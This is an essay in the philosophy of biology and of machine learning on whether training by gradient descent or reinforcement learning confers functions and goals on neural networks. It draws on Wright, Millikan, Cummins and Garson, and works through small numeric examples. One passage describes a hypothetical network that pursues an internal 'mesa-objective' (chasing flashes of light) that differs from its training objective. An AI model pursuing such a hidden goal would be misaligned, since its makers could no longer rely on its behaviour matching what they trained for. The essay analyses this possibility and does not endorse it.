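# Selection-history accounts of goals in trained neural networks

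## Functions as selected effects, and the argument about trained networks

In the philosophy of biology, a selected-effects theory explains what it means for a part of a living thing to have a function, something it is supposed to do rather than merely happens to do. On this theory, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait persisted or spread. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them leave descendants. Philosophers also call the theory etiological because it defines a thing's function by how the thing came about. They developed it from the 1970s onward to account for the functions of organs and instincts, and some then used it to explain how a thought can be about something.

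The theory has an obvious application to artificial neural networks. Engineers set up a training process that repeatedly alters a network in whatever direction improves a score, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. If a roughly similar history gives a heart its purpose, training may give a network one too, and one might go further and infer from that history what the network is trying to achieve.

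Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier they presented in 2012, to sort photographs into 1000 categories by lowering the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Whether lowering the loss is AlexNet's purpose is a separate question from whether it is AlexNet's goal, in whatever thin sense a machine could want anything. A heart, for example, has the purpose of pumping but wants nothing. AlexNet may be like the heart, or it may have a purpose and a goal that coincide, or talk of its purpose may only describe what Krizhevsky and his colleagues wanted. A network may also have one purpose and pursue a different goal, which is the possibility that most concerns people who work on AI safety.

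### How training changes a network

A neural network is a very long calculation. It takes in numbers (for AlexNet, the colour values of an image's pixels), combines them layer by layer using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs other numbers. AlexNet outputs a list of probabilities, one for each category. With random weights, this list is worthless. Everything the network later does well is a result of training, which changes the weights.

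Butlin (2022) outlines the procedure in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. The training program draws an image from a labelled collection and feeds it to the network, which outputs a probability for each label. The program compares these probabilities with the correct label, adjusts the weights to make that label slightly more probable, and moves on to another image. A common loss for this kind of task is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. For a picture of a panda, the loss is about 2.3 if AlexNet gives "panda" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gives a probability of 0.9.

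Gradient descent is the rule for the adjustment. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. (Backpropagation is the method of calculation that makes this affordable for millions of weights at once.) It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

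Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The rule adjusts each weight using only the slope of the loss, without reference to pandas or anything else the network might be aiming at. Yet after many steps, as Butlin notes, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet may correlate with images of pandas, and combinations of weights through which that pattern leads to the output "panda" will tend to persist through further training. They persist because of what they do, which reminds philosophers of natural selection.

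Other networks learn from a reward, a number that arrives after each output but doesn't indicate what the right output would have been. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a network called DQN to play Atari video games, with the game score as the reward. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and produces a joystick action. An action that leaves the score unchanged may still be necessary for scoring later, so DQN estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, not just the immediate reward. The training program moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the network's own (slightly discounted) estimate for the best action in the next situation. With repetition, this raises the estimates for the earlier moves that made a high score possible.

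The training objective is the loss that training lowers or the reward that it raises. The trained network may itself search among possible outputs for one that scores well by some standard represented within it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, call that internal standard a mesa-objective. It need not match the training objective. If points in a game always arrived with a flash of light during training, a network that searched for flashes would earn exactly as many points in training as one that searched for points.

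### From Wright's formula to proper functions

Larry Wright published the first developed philosophical defence of the selected-effects idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the 1976 wording of his analysis, in which X has the function Z if and only if Z is a result of X's being there and "X is there because it does (results in) Z". Wright meant this to hold for artifacts as well as organs. The handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* illustrates the idea with windshield wipers, whose capacity to remove water explains why the manufacturer put them on the car.

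The second condition separates a function from a side effect. Hearts pump blood and also make a throbbing noise, and no heart in history did much of one without the other. But hearts are there because they pump, not because they throb. Even a useful effect is a lucky accident if it played no part in explaining why the thing exists. Heart sounds can benefit an animal, since a doctor listening through a stethoscope may catch a disease in time, but nobody concludes that throbbing is what hearts are for.

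What kind of "because" is this, though? Wright did not intend it as shorthand for a claim about the past performance of earlier hearts, and Ruth Millikan thinks that he left it unexplained. Her own theory is often grouped with his, but Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, insists that the two analyses do not overlap at all, precisely because hers is a straightforward claim about history. In her rough statement of it, an item has a "proper function" if it meets either of two conditions:

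- The item is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items which, partly thanks to the very properties copied, actually performed the function, and the item exists because they did so.
- The item is the product of some earlier device which has that function itself, and which normally gets the function performed by producing items of this sort.

Hearts meet the first condition. The second gives what Millikan calls derived proper functions, and it allows something new to have a function. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* retells one of her examples, a chameleon with mechanisms whose function is to hide it by matching its skin to its surroundings. When the animal is against a shade of green that none of its ancestors ever met, the resulting arrangement of pigment has the function of hiding it against that green, although no earlier arrangement of that kind ever hid anything.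 A trained network has many internal states without precedents, so the second condition may matter more for networks than the first, which concerns copies.

Karen Neander's 1991 version is narrower. Roughly, the function of a part of an organism is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors or their kin to reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. This definition is meant for physiology. Applied literally to AlexNet, it yields no function, because AlexNet has neither genes nor ancestors in the required sense. A selected-effects account of networks therefore has to start from a broader version, such as Millikan's, which also covers tools, words, customs and learned behaviour, or from one that counts learning as a kind of selection.

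An old objection to defining "function" in terms of natural selection is that William Harvey described the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, without ever having heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not reporting what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition is theoretical, like "water is H₂O", and identifies what lies behind the cases people already recognise. I think it follows that ordinary usage cannot settle whether the theory is right about networks. If an engineer says "the function of this network is to classify images" without thinking of its training history, that is not evidence for or against the theory.

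A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection shaped for flight, but their function is not flying. Some defenders of the theory, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths, therefore hold that recent selection determines a trait's function. This qualification is easy to overlook when applying the theory to neural networks, but it matters there too, because a modern network's training may also run through several stages with different objectives.

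### Room for malfunction

The best argument for defining a thing's function by its history is that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. A can opener so badly made that it will never open a can is still a can opener. Millikan points out that failure need not be rare, since a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. The function of a sperm cell is to fertilise an egg, but nearly all sperm cells die without doing so.

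Wright's formula has trouble with a heart that cannot pump, because its first condition requires that Z actually result from X's presence. Millikan objects to loosening the condition to say that X "tends to" bring about Z, because any threshold for how strong the tendency must be would be arbitrary. Saying that most hearts pump does not help either, because it does not explain why the useless heart belongs to the same category as the working ones. Similarity is not enough, since a piece of driftwood is not an oar just because it is shaped exactly like one. Descent explains the shared category without appealing to similarity. The diseased heart belongs with the others because it comes from the same line of copies, and it counts as defective because it cannot do what earlier members of the line did to keep the line going.

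Opponents of the selected-effects theory accept that any rival must account for malfunction. *A Modal Theory of Function* (Nanay 2010) gives the example of a heart that skips a beat, which still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it at that moment.

Philosophers often call functions "normative" for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word usually means only that the notion of function allows for a difference between working properly and malfunctioning. If a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin and secretes none, it falls short of a standard set by its history, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do something about it.

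This is also much of the theory's appeal for machine learning. When AlexNet labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon", one would like to say that the network has performed incorrectly, not just that the user dislikes the result. If AlexNet's function is to classify images, the wrong label is a failure to perform it. But that judgment depends on identifying the function correctly. If the function were to produce whatever label people had attached to pictures with this texture, the same output might be a success.

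### The leaking gas hose

Many things that have no function also persist because of their effects. Christopher Boorse gave the best-known counterexample to Wright's account in 1976. A hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas overcomes anyone who comes to repair it, so the leak stays. The leak meets both of Wright's conditions, since the poisoning of repairers results from the leak's being there, and the leak is still there because it poisons them. Wright's formula therefore implies that the leak has the function of poisoning repairers, which is absurd because a hole in a hose is not for anything.

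The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second case with the same structure. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip lasts because it lets the current through. Wright conceded in 2010 that, on his original analysis, the function of the man's grip is to let electricity run through him. He proposed adding a requirement that the effect be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means an adaptive effect. This rules out the pole case, and presumably the hose case, but it is unclear what a virtue would be outside biology. The people who trained AlexNet consider a low loss a virtue. If their approval is what makes it one, the function no longer comes from the selection history alone.

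Millikan and Neander restrict the theory in another way, by requiring a history of selection. This excludes Boorse's leak, which stayed where it was but was neither copied from earlier leaks that poisoned repairers nor selected over less poisonous ones. The requirement also excludes flukes. Capraru imagines a pig whose ears, looking eerie by moonlight, once frightened off a wolf. The pig lived to have descendants, but their ears are not for frightening wolves, because selection never favoured pigs' ears for doing that.

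The restriction seems to deny functions to some traits that have them. In 1993 Philip Kitcher imagined a population of moths with a wing pattern that camouflages them and that selection favoured long ago. More recently a few moths with even better camouflage appeared, but they died before they could spread because somebody happened to spray insecticide where they lived. The old pattern has therefore persisted lately by accident rather than by selection, yet surely it is still for camouflage. Godfrey-Smith accepts that if traits often persist through inertia of this sort, they lack many of the functions that biologists ascribe to them. Capraru instead replaces the requirement of selection with the condition that the item's effect must contribute to an end state of whatever produced the item. An end state is one that a system tends to reach from many starting points by adjusting to disturbances,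 as a homing pigeon corrects for the wind. Animals produce their own wings and ears and have such end states, above all survival and reproduction. As far as I can see, Boorse's leak would have no function on this proposal, since no such system made it in the service of an end.

Training a neural network does not obviously resemble natural selection. It usually changes the weights of a single network, with no population of rival networks reproducing in proportion to their success. Philosophers who want learning to confer functions have therefore loosened the requirement of reproduction. Nicholas Shea lists learning from feedback alongside natural selection as a source of functions, and Justin Garson has argued that some things can count as selected because they were retained where others were not, even if they were never copied. But the leak in the gas hose also persists without being copied,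 so a theory broad enough to include trained weights needs some other reason to deny that the leak has a function.

### Functions without history

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) rejects the basic assumption of the historical approach. He argues that most earlier accounts wrongly assume that we cite a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. This assumption is reasonable for artifacts. Somebody put the pointer on the sundial because they believed it would cast a shadow and show the time, so naming its function gives their reason. But nobody put hearts into vertebrates for a reason, so Cummins argues that explaining the presence of hearts by what they do cites something that had no causal influence on their being there.

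Cummins denies that natural selection is the missing causal link. Some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water. In fresh water this keeps the cell from bursting. Marine species have the vacuole too, although they face the opposite problem, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. An organism has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one. Selection removes bad plans, but it does not rewrite any plan based on how well it worked.

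A defender of selected effects can answer part of this. Millikan's definition refers to what earlier hearts did, and earlier events can cause later ones; if those hearts had not pumped, there would be no vertebrates with hearts today. Cummins's narrower claim, that success never alters the plan itself, is harder to dismiss when applied to genes, but it is plainly false of gradient descent. The training program scores the network's output and uses the score to determine how to change the weights that produced it. In this one respect, a trained network fits the historical theory better than an organism does.

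Cummins defines functions by their present explanatory role instead of their history. A part has a function relative to an analysis of some capacity of a larger system if what the part can do helps to explain how the system has that capacity. His model is an assembly line, which can produce a car because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks come in a certain order. A worker's function is the task that figures in that explanation, regardless of how the worker came to be there. Similarly, hearts function as pumps because their pumping helps to explain how the circulatory system transports oxygen and food. One could also cite the heart's throbbing in an analysis of the system's capacity to make noise, but that analysis would be pointless because the parts do hardly anything simpler than what the whole does. Cummins thinks talk of functions becomes more appropriate the more the organisation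 of the parts has to explain, and he admits that this is a matter of degree.

Taking a network apart to see how it works is Cummins's kind of analysis. The internal pattern in AlexNet that correlates with pandas functions as a panda detector relative to an explanation of how the network labels pandas. It would have that function even if the weights had arisen by chance. The account therefore has the advantage that one can find functions by inspecting the network, without records of its training. It also has two limits that matter for a question about goals.

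One of them concerns malfunction. Cummins holds that whatever functions as a pump in a system must be capable of pumping there. A heart that has lost this capacity has therefore lost the function, though he allows in a footnote that people speak otherwise when they have a designer's intentions in mind. Millikan accordingly thinks that he has given a good theory of something else. She would say that he has explained what it is to function *as* something, which is different from having a function in the sense of a purpose. Clouds, for example, function as producers of rain in the water cycle, but they are not for anything. I find this distinction convincing, and several defenders of selected effects, including Neander and Capraru, use both notions.

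The other limit is that Cummins functions belong to parts. A whole organism has one only as part of something larger, such as a hive. Likewise, AlexNet as a whole would have a function only within a larger system, perhaps a program that sorts a user's photographs, and it might have a different function in another program. Such a function depends on how people use the network, so it doesn't provide a standard that stays with the network from one use to the next, whereas a goal of the network's own presumably would.

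### The argument from selection to goals

The selected-effects theory does promise such a standard, and it is easy to see how one might get from there to a claim about what trained networks are after. The argument runs as follows:

1. Gradient descent selects, in the sense that the selected-effects theory needs.
2. What it selects for is a low loss or a high reward.
3. Whatever selection favoured a system for doing is that system's goal.

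Therefore a trained network's goal is its training objective.

If the argument is sound, an engineer could learn any network's goal by looking up how it was trained. The imaginary network that searches for flashes of light because flashes always came with points would still have the goal of scoring points, and it would be malfunctioning when it chased a flash that brought none. If the argument fails, the training record wouldn't settle what a network's goal is, though it might still be good evidence of the goal. Someone who accepts the claims about selection but rejects the step to goals would hold that AlexNet's function is to lower the loss but that it has no goals.

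The step from selection to goals is the most open to objection of the three. The heart is a counterexample to it as it stands, since selection favoured hearts for pumping and a heart has no goals. Neander's definition also assigns functions only to the parts of organisms, whereas the argument concerns a whole network. Butlin treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways of being subject to a standard. He holds that AlexNet performs the function of classifying images but pursues no goal, while DQN qualifies as an agent because its training was sensitive to the way one output makes later rewards possible. Anyone explaining what must be added to a function to get a goal will probably have to address what the network represents, and what happens to a goal if it depends on a history that ended when the engineers stopped adjusting the weights.

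The claim that training selects for a low loss is less certain than it looks, because the changes that lower the loss also have other effects. Pumping and throbbing went together in every ancestral heart, and we can tell them apart on this theory only because pumping explains why hearts survived and throbbing does not. In AlexNet's training, the changes that lowered the loss also raised the probability of the correct label and made the network better at telling pandas from other things, at least in photographs like those in the collection. It is unclear which of these effects training selected for. With DQN, even the the phrase "the training objective" is ambiguous. Gradient descent directly reduces the error in the network's estimates of future reward, and the score rises because the network acts on better estimates, so the phrase could mean reducing the error or raising the score. Philosophers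 of biology have argued for decades about how to identify the effect that was selected for when several effects always occurred together.

The argument depends on whether gradient descent is a form of selection. Butlin describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones, and at that level of description it does resemble natural selection. But Millikan's first condition requires copies, and an updated set of weights is not obviously a copy of the previous set. A single network trained by gradient descent also has no competitors, as Kitcher's moths did, unless one counts the nearby weight settings that the program could have moved to but did not.

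## Whether gradient descent is selection of the required kind

In a hypothetical population of moths, half are dark and half are pale. Each dark moth leaves three surviving offspring on average, and each pale moth leaves two. If offspring take after their parents, 60 per cent of the next generation will be dark, and about 69 per cent of the generation after that, without any individual moth changing colour. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, some way of copying traits from parent to offspring, and a difference in reproduction that depends on those traits.

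Training AlexNet repeatedly replaces one set of weights with another. The biologist Richard Lewontin distinguished variational change, in which a collection changes because the mix of its members does, from transformational change, in which the individual things change, as people do when they age. Gradient descent on a single network is transformational. If functions require variational change, the first premise of the argument from selection to goals is false. Defenders of the premise need to find either a population in training or a theory of function that doesn't require one.

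### Retention without copying

Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory drops the requirement of copying. He defines a trait's function as an activity that led to the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. In the developing nervous system, for example, several nerve cells at first make contact with the same muscle fibre, and all but one withdraw as the animal grows. The surviving contact has no ancestors or descendants, but it is still there because of what it did.

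The phrase "within a population" keeps the theory from assigning functions too broadly. A hard rock on a beach outlasts a soft one because it is hard, but hardness is not its function. Garson argues that the rocks do not form a population in the relevant sense, because how long one lasts does not affect the others' prospects. Nerve endings on a muscle fibre do affect one another's prospects. The leak in Boorse's gas hose does not compete with anything, so it has no function under the theory either.

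AlexNet has no obvious population for selection to act on. The successive settings of its weights do not qualify, since no two of them exist at the same time. The individual weights are a better candidate because they exist side by side and contribute to the same outputs. They compete in the sense that once some of them have brought an output close to the correct one, little error remains to drive changes in the others. But unlike nerve endings, which disappear when they lose, a weight that loses usually stays in the network with a different value.

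Whole networks sometimes compete more literally. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* describes how, in 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues built an object-recognition model by trying various architectures (ways of arranging the layers) and choosing the one that performed best. Because the chosen network outperformed actual rivals, it could have a function on Garson's theory, but that function would depend on the engineers having tried alternatives. This selection also explains little about why any particular weight has its value, since gradient descent set the weights.

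Nicholas Shea's account of functions does not require a population. As Butlin presents it, Shea lists several processes that can stabilise a feature through its effects, rather than giving a single formula for all functions. A feature stabilised in one of these ways has the function of producing the effects that stabilised it. Shea includes learning from feedback alongside natural selection because both build complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly (in varied circumstances and despite disturbances), often by means of representations.

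Excluding the leaking hose is fair only if there is a good reason for what the list includes. Shea takes his reason from cognitive science, where explanations that appeal to representations succeed because the pattern they rely on is common in nature. Butlin extends this reasoning to machines, where learning from feedback also builds complicated adaptations step by step, and the resulting systems also produce outcomes robustly. He adds that every real form of learning itself has a function, because either evolution or a designer produced it. The process by which escaping gas keeps repairers away has no such function.

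Butlin's last point does exclude the leak, but it makes the functions of AlexNet's weights depend on Krizhevsky and colleagues having built the training program for a purpose. Selection is then no longer the only source of those functions. Millikan's notion of derived functions would then make selection by gradient descent unnecessary, because the training program has the function of producing weights that lower the loss, and the weights inherit a function from the program whether or not it works by selection. This may be the easiest way to establish that networks have functions, but it is not available to someone who wants a network's function to be independent of what its makers were trying to do.

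### What corresponds to what

Butlin grants that the analogy between natural selection and learning is imperfect, but he identifies five elements that both have. For AlexNet they come out as follows:

| Element | In natural selection | In AlexNet's training |
|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that persist or change | A population and its traits | The network and its weights |
| An environment | The organisms' surroundings | The collection of labelled photographs |
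| Inputs from the environment | The conditions that face a new generation | A photograph |
| Outputs, which depend on the features | What the organisms do as a result of their traits | A probability for each label |
| Feedback that determines which features persist | The number of offspring | The correct label, from which the program computes the loss |

In this scheme, the network corresponds to the whole population, and nothing in training corresponds to an individual moth. The five elements do not include differences between members, which natural selection requires. The mapping therefore fits Shea's account much better than Garson's. It supports the claim that effects determine which features persist in both processes, but it leaves open whether they do so in the same way.

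### Directed changes

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection as part of their case that large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, have internal states that represent the world. Some theories of representation require such states to have emerged from a selective process. Goldstein and Levinstein think training meets this requirement because configurations of weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, just as traits that increase fitness are. The crucial disanalogy, they say, is that mutations are random while training moves the weights toward lower loss. But they deny that this matters, since both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

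This reply cannot support the argument about trained networks, because it assumes the argument's last premise, that an optimisation process gives its product a goal. A better reply is that the selected-effects theory defines a trait's function by why the trait persisted, regardless of how the variants arose. If soot on trees somehow made mutations for dark wings more common, dark wings could still have the function of camouflage, provided that birds then ate fewer of the dark moths.

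The proviso matters, however, because plain gradient descent has no test like the one in the moth example. The imaginary moths' variation comes from a biased source, but the moths are then tested, and those that fail die. Gradient descent calculates a direction, takes a step, and continues from the new weights without checking whether they do better than the old ones.

A network with three weights is enough to show this. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\text{output} - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct output. Training repeats a single example, with input (1, 1, 0) and $y = 1$. The weights start at (0, 0, 0.3), and the step size is 0.1.

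For each weight, the slope of the loss is the error (output minus $y$) multiplied by that weight's input. The output starts at 0, so the error is −1 and the slopes are −1, −1 and 0. The first step changes the weights to (0.1, 0.1, 0.3). The output is now 0.2 and the error is −0.8, so the second step gives (0.18, 0.18, 0.3). Every step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights approach (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), where the loss is zero.

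When the program first raised $w_1$, the weight was zero and had never contributed to an output. The program raised it because a small increase would reduce the loss. By the second step $w_1$ had helped a little, and the program raised it by 0.08 instead of 0.1. Success made the next change smaller, whereas among moths it leads to more moths with the same trait.

Past effects do help to explain why the weights eventually stop changing. They stop because together they now produce the right output. If something lowered $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.4, further training would raise both weights, to 0.45 and 0.55, and so return the output to 1. Training therefore keeps the sum of the two weights steady, not the value of either. This fits Butlin's talk of preserving *combinations* of weights. The example also contains the kind of competition that Garson's theory requires. If $w_2$ had started at 0.8, it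 would have ended at 0.9 and $w_1$ would have reached only 0.1.

Raising the step size to 1.5 shows the effect of the missing test. The first step takes $w_1$ and $w_2$ to 1.5 each, which raises the output to 3 and the loss from 0.5 to 2. The next step takes both weights to −1.5 and the loss to 8. The program keeps each of these worse settings because it never compares them with the previous ones. Engineers avoid this by choosing steps small enough for the slope to predict the result, but then that prediction determines which settings the program keeps, as survival determines which moths remain.

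A network can also be trained by actual trials. A program makes many copies of the network, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, measures each copy's loss, and shifts the original weights towards those of the copies that did better. With enough copies, the resulting step is almost the same as the one gradient descent would take. (For the three-weight network, the right weighting of the trials makes the average step exactly the same.) If functions require rivals that really existed, a network trained by trials can have functions while another trained by gradient descent has none, even though their weights were practically identical throughout training.

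It seems arbitrary to grant functions to the network trained by trials and deny them to the one trained by gradient descent. Both have the weights they have because of how those weights affect the loss, and the gradient is a way to calculate, with less computation, what the trials would have measured. A historical theory can accept such a difference, as it does with Millikan's oar-shaped driftwood, but the driftwood got its shape for reasons unrelated to rowing. This is a reason to prefer Shea's account to Garson's for networks, though preferring it means admitting that gradient descent is selection only in an extended sense.

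### Selection among sampled actions

Some methods of reinforcement learning come much closer to the original sense. In a policy-gradient method, the network outputs a probability for each available action, the program draws one action at random according to those probabilities, and a reward follows. The program then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \, (R - b) \, \nabla_w \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

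Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to the chosen action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, often an average of past rewards. The last factor, $\nabla_w \log \pi(a \mid s)$, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The update makes the action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

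Suppose a network chooses between left and right, where going left earns 1, going right earns nothing, and the baseline is 0.5. A single weight $w$, starting at zero, sets the probability of going left at $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is initially 0.5. If the network happens to go left, the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the probability of going left rises to about 0.506. If it happens to go right, the reward is below the baseline, so the probability of going right falls by the same amount.

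The resemblance to the moths is quite exact in the simplest policy-gradient setup, where the network has one adjustable score for each action and a higher score makes the action more probable. In the standard equation for selection in a large population, a variant's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the variant's fitness and the average fitness. Similarly, the average change in an action's score is the step size times the action's probability times the difference between its average reward and the average reward overall. Actions correspond to variants, and their probabilities correspond to shares. The network also has to try an action to discover its reward, so which actions training strengthens depends on their actual results.

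In policy-gradient training, later actions of a given kind occur because earlier ones of that kind succeeded. This is close to what Millikan's condition about copies was meant to capture, even though actions do not have offspring. However, the program still adjusts the weights by calculating how small changes to them would affect the probability of an action. Policy-gradient training therefore gives the best case for saying that behaviour was selected, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that each internal part was.

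DQN is an intermediate case, since it tries out actions and receives real scores but uses them to correct its estimates of future reward. Language models often go through both kinds of training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a long phase of gradient descent on next-word prediction, followed by an optional phase in which humans or other AI systems rate the model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-3 after it had learned to predict text. Such a model owes some of its dispositions to gradients calculated during text prediction and others to how the answers it gave were rated, and a strict version of the selected-effects theory might treat the two differently.

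### Weights that persist without doing anything

In the three-weight network, $w_3$ stays at 0.3 throughout training. Its input is always zero, so it never affects the output, and the slope of the loss with respect to it is always zero.

The selected-effects theory correctly assigns no function to $w_3$. The example is a problem only for the loose description of training as a process that keeps what works and changes what doesn't. Training also keeps whatever makes no difference, so a weight's survival is not evidence that it has a function. Such a weight may not remain harmless. If the trained network later receives the input (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1.3, and the extra 0.3 comes from a value that was present before training and was never selected for.

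Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Let the penalty be $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$. Each step now also shrinks every weight by 1 per cent. Nothing counteracts the shrinkage of $w_3$, which drops to about 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 230. The other two weights settle at about 0.476, giving an output of about 0.95. There, decay subtracts roughly 0.005 from each of them at every step, and the gradient from the small remaining error adds the same amount back.

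Weight decay shrinks an idle weight toward zero, while a useful weight persists because it is useful. This adds the elimination that was missing from the competition between weights, which makes Garson's theory easier to apply. It also provides a continuing explanation for why $w_1$ keeps its value. Without decay, once the loss reaches zero, training does no more to maintain $w_1$ than $w_3$. However, training with decay no longer minimizes error alone, since it trades some accuracy for smaller weights.

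### A vestige in image classifiers

A trained network can retain more of its own past than Elber-Dorozko's contrast between brains and machine-learning models allows. Elber-Dorozko describes the models that neuroscientists compare to brains as constrained only by the task they must perform, which might lead one to expect few leftovers in them. Brains, by contrast, have many capacities that are side effects of selection for something else. People can play chess, for example, but evolution did not shape brains for chess. Elber-Dorozko therefore sensibly warns neuroscientists against explaining similarities between brains and models by saying that both adapted to the same task.

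In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied neurons that respond much more strongly to one category of image than to the others. Earlier researchers had found such neurons throughout image classifiers, but could switch off the ones in early and intermediate layers with little effect on accuracy. This left it unclear why networks develop them.

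The team trained ten copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier with four successive blocks of layers, from different random starting weights for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. They measured each neuron's selectivity by taking its average response to the category that activates it most, subtracting its average response to the rest, and dividing by the sum of the two. Scores range from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every category, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks during the first epoch. In the first three blocks it fell again within a few epochs and then levelled off, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two and 0.4 in the third. In the last block, which has to tell the categories apart, it stayed at about 0.7.

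They then switched off neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third blocks, this did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, while the pattern was less clear in the second block. But in all three of these blocks, switching off neurons at random did more damage at every epoch than switching off the most selective ones first.

The most informative experiment penalised class selectivity in the first three blocks during training, with five networks in each condition. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy suffered and had not recovered after 60 epochs with the penalty still in place. When it began at any point after the first epoch, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones, so selectivity seems to matter mainly during that epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective neurons in the early and intermediate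 layers are a vestige of a short period in which the network needed them.

The networks tolerated a heavy penalty on selectivity later in training, which is strong evidence that they can do without it then, but the evidence that they need it at the start is weaker. Networks penalized for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, so early selectivity may speed up learning without being necessary. Encouraging extra selectivity in the early epochs also harmed accuracy, and both raising and lowering selectivity made networks overuse a few categories for a while. Some of the damage may therefore come from disturbing a network at a sensitive stage.

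The team used weight decay, but it did not remove the vestige. With their initial settings, a weight that had no effect on the loss would shrink by about 40 per cent each epoch and almost vanish within ten. The surviving neurons may still do something useful, or their responses may have become weak. The selectivity score cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it is a ratio, so halving all of a neuron's responses leaves it unchanged.

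If the whole history of such a neuron counts towards its function, one of its functions in the finished network is to support the crude solutions that the network relied on in its first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that later layers used class-selective signals from earlier layers as a shortcut at that stage. The finished network no longer uses the shortcut, so the neuron would count as failing to perform a function that is no longer needed. By the same reasoning, a penguin's flippers would count as failing because they don't enable it to fly. Some philosophers count only recent selection to avoid such results.

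On the recent-selection view, a neuron's early role doesn't count toward its function. The neuron can still have a function if later training kept it for some other effect, but its preference for one category would then be a leftover with no function. This is quite likely for many of these neurons, because a score of 0.3 means that a neuron responds to its preferred category not quite twice as strongly as to the others, so it can still have many other effects in the network.

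But "recent" is hard to define for a network. Without weight decay, the three-weight network eventually reaches a point where another thousand steps change practically nothing. If only those steps count, $w_1$ has no more of a function than $w_3$, although $w_1$ is half of the reason the output is correct. Kitcher's moths raised the same difficulty, since their wing pattern had lately persisted through inertia. Weight decay removes the difficulty because it keeps shrinking $w_1$, so training has to keep restoring it up to the last step. For networks trained without weight decay, a defender of the recent-selection view could say that $w_1$ has its function because training would have corrected the output if $w_1$ had drifted. That gives the intuitively right answer, but it makes the function depend on a counterfactual, whereas the selected-effects theory was supposed to base functions on actual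 history.

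## Which effect was selected for when several occurred together

A frog snaps its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In the ponds where frogs evolved, such things were mostly flies, which are food for frogs. Natural selection presumably preserved the visual mechanism that triggers the snap because of what it did, but it detected flies, food, and small, dark, moving things all at once. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet tossed past it, the mechanism has failed if its function is to detect food, but not if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

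The claim that training selects for low loss or high reward runs into the same difficulty, because whatever earns a network its reward also has other effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two reasons why the frog's case is hard. First, several features always occurred together, since the flies in the frog's surroundings were more or less the same things as the small, dark, moving things. Second, the effects form a chain. Detecting something small and dark let the frog catch it, catching it fed the frog, and feeding helped the frog survive and reproduce. The standard solution for coinciding features does not work for chains.

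### Features that always came together

Jerry Fodor used the frog example to object to theories that use functions to explain what a mental state is about. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided, then snapping at flies was exactly as adaptive as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection therefore gives no reason to prefer either description. A biologist may still choose one, but then the function depends on the biologist's choice. Fodor later extended the argument to every explanation by adaptation, and to the idea that selection favours a trait for one of its properties rather than another. A selected-effects theorist who accepted the extended argument could no longer say that hearts are for pumping rather than for throbbing.

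The usual reply relies on Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. There is selection of every feature that spreads, but selection for only the features that helped cause the spread. Suppose the gene that darkens a moth's wings also shortens its antennae, so the two features always spread together. Birds overlook these moths because of their dark wings, and would eat a pale moth with short antennae as readily as any other pale moth. So there was selection for dark wings, but only selection of short antennae. The distinction applies even if the two features never occurred separately, as long as they have different effects.

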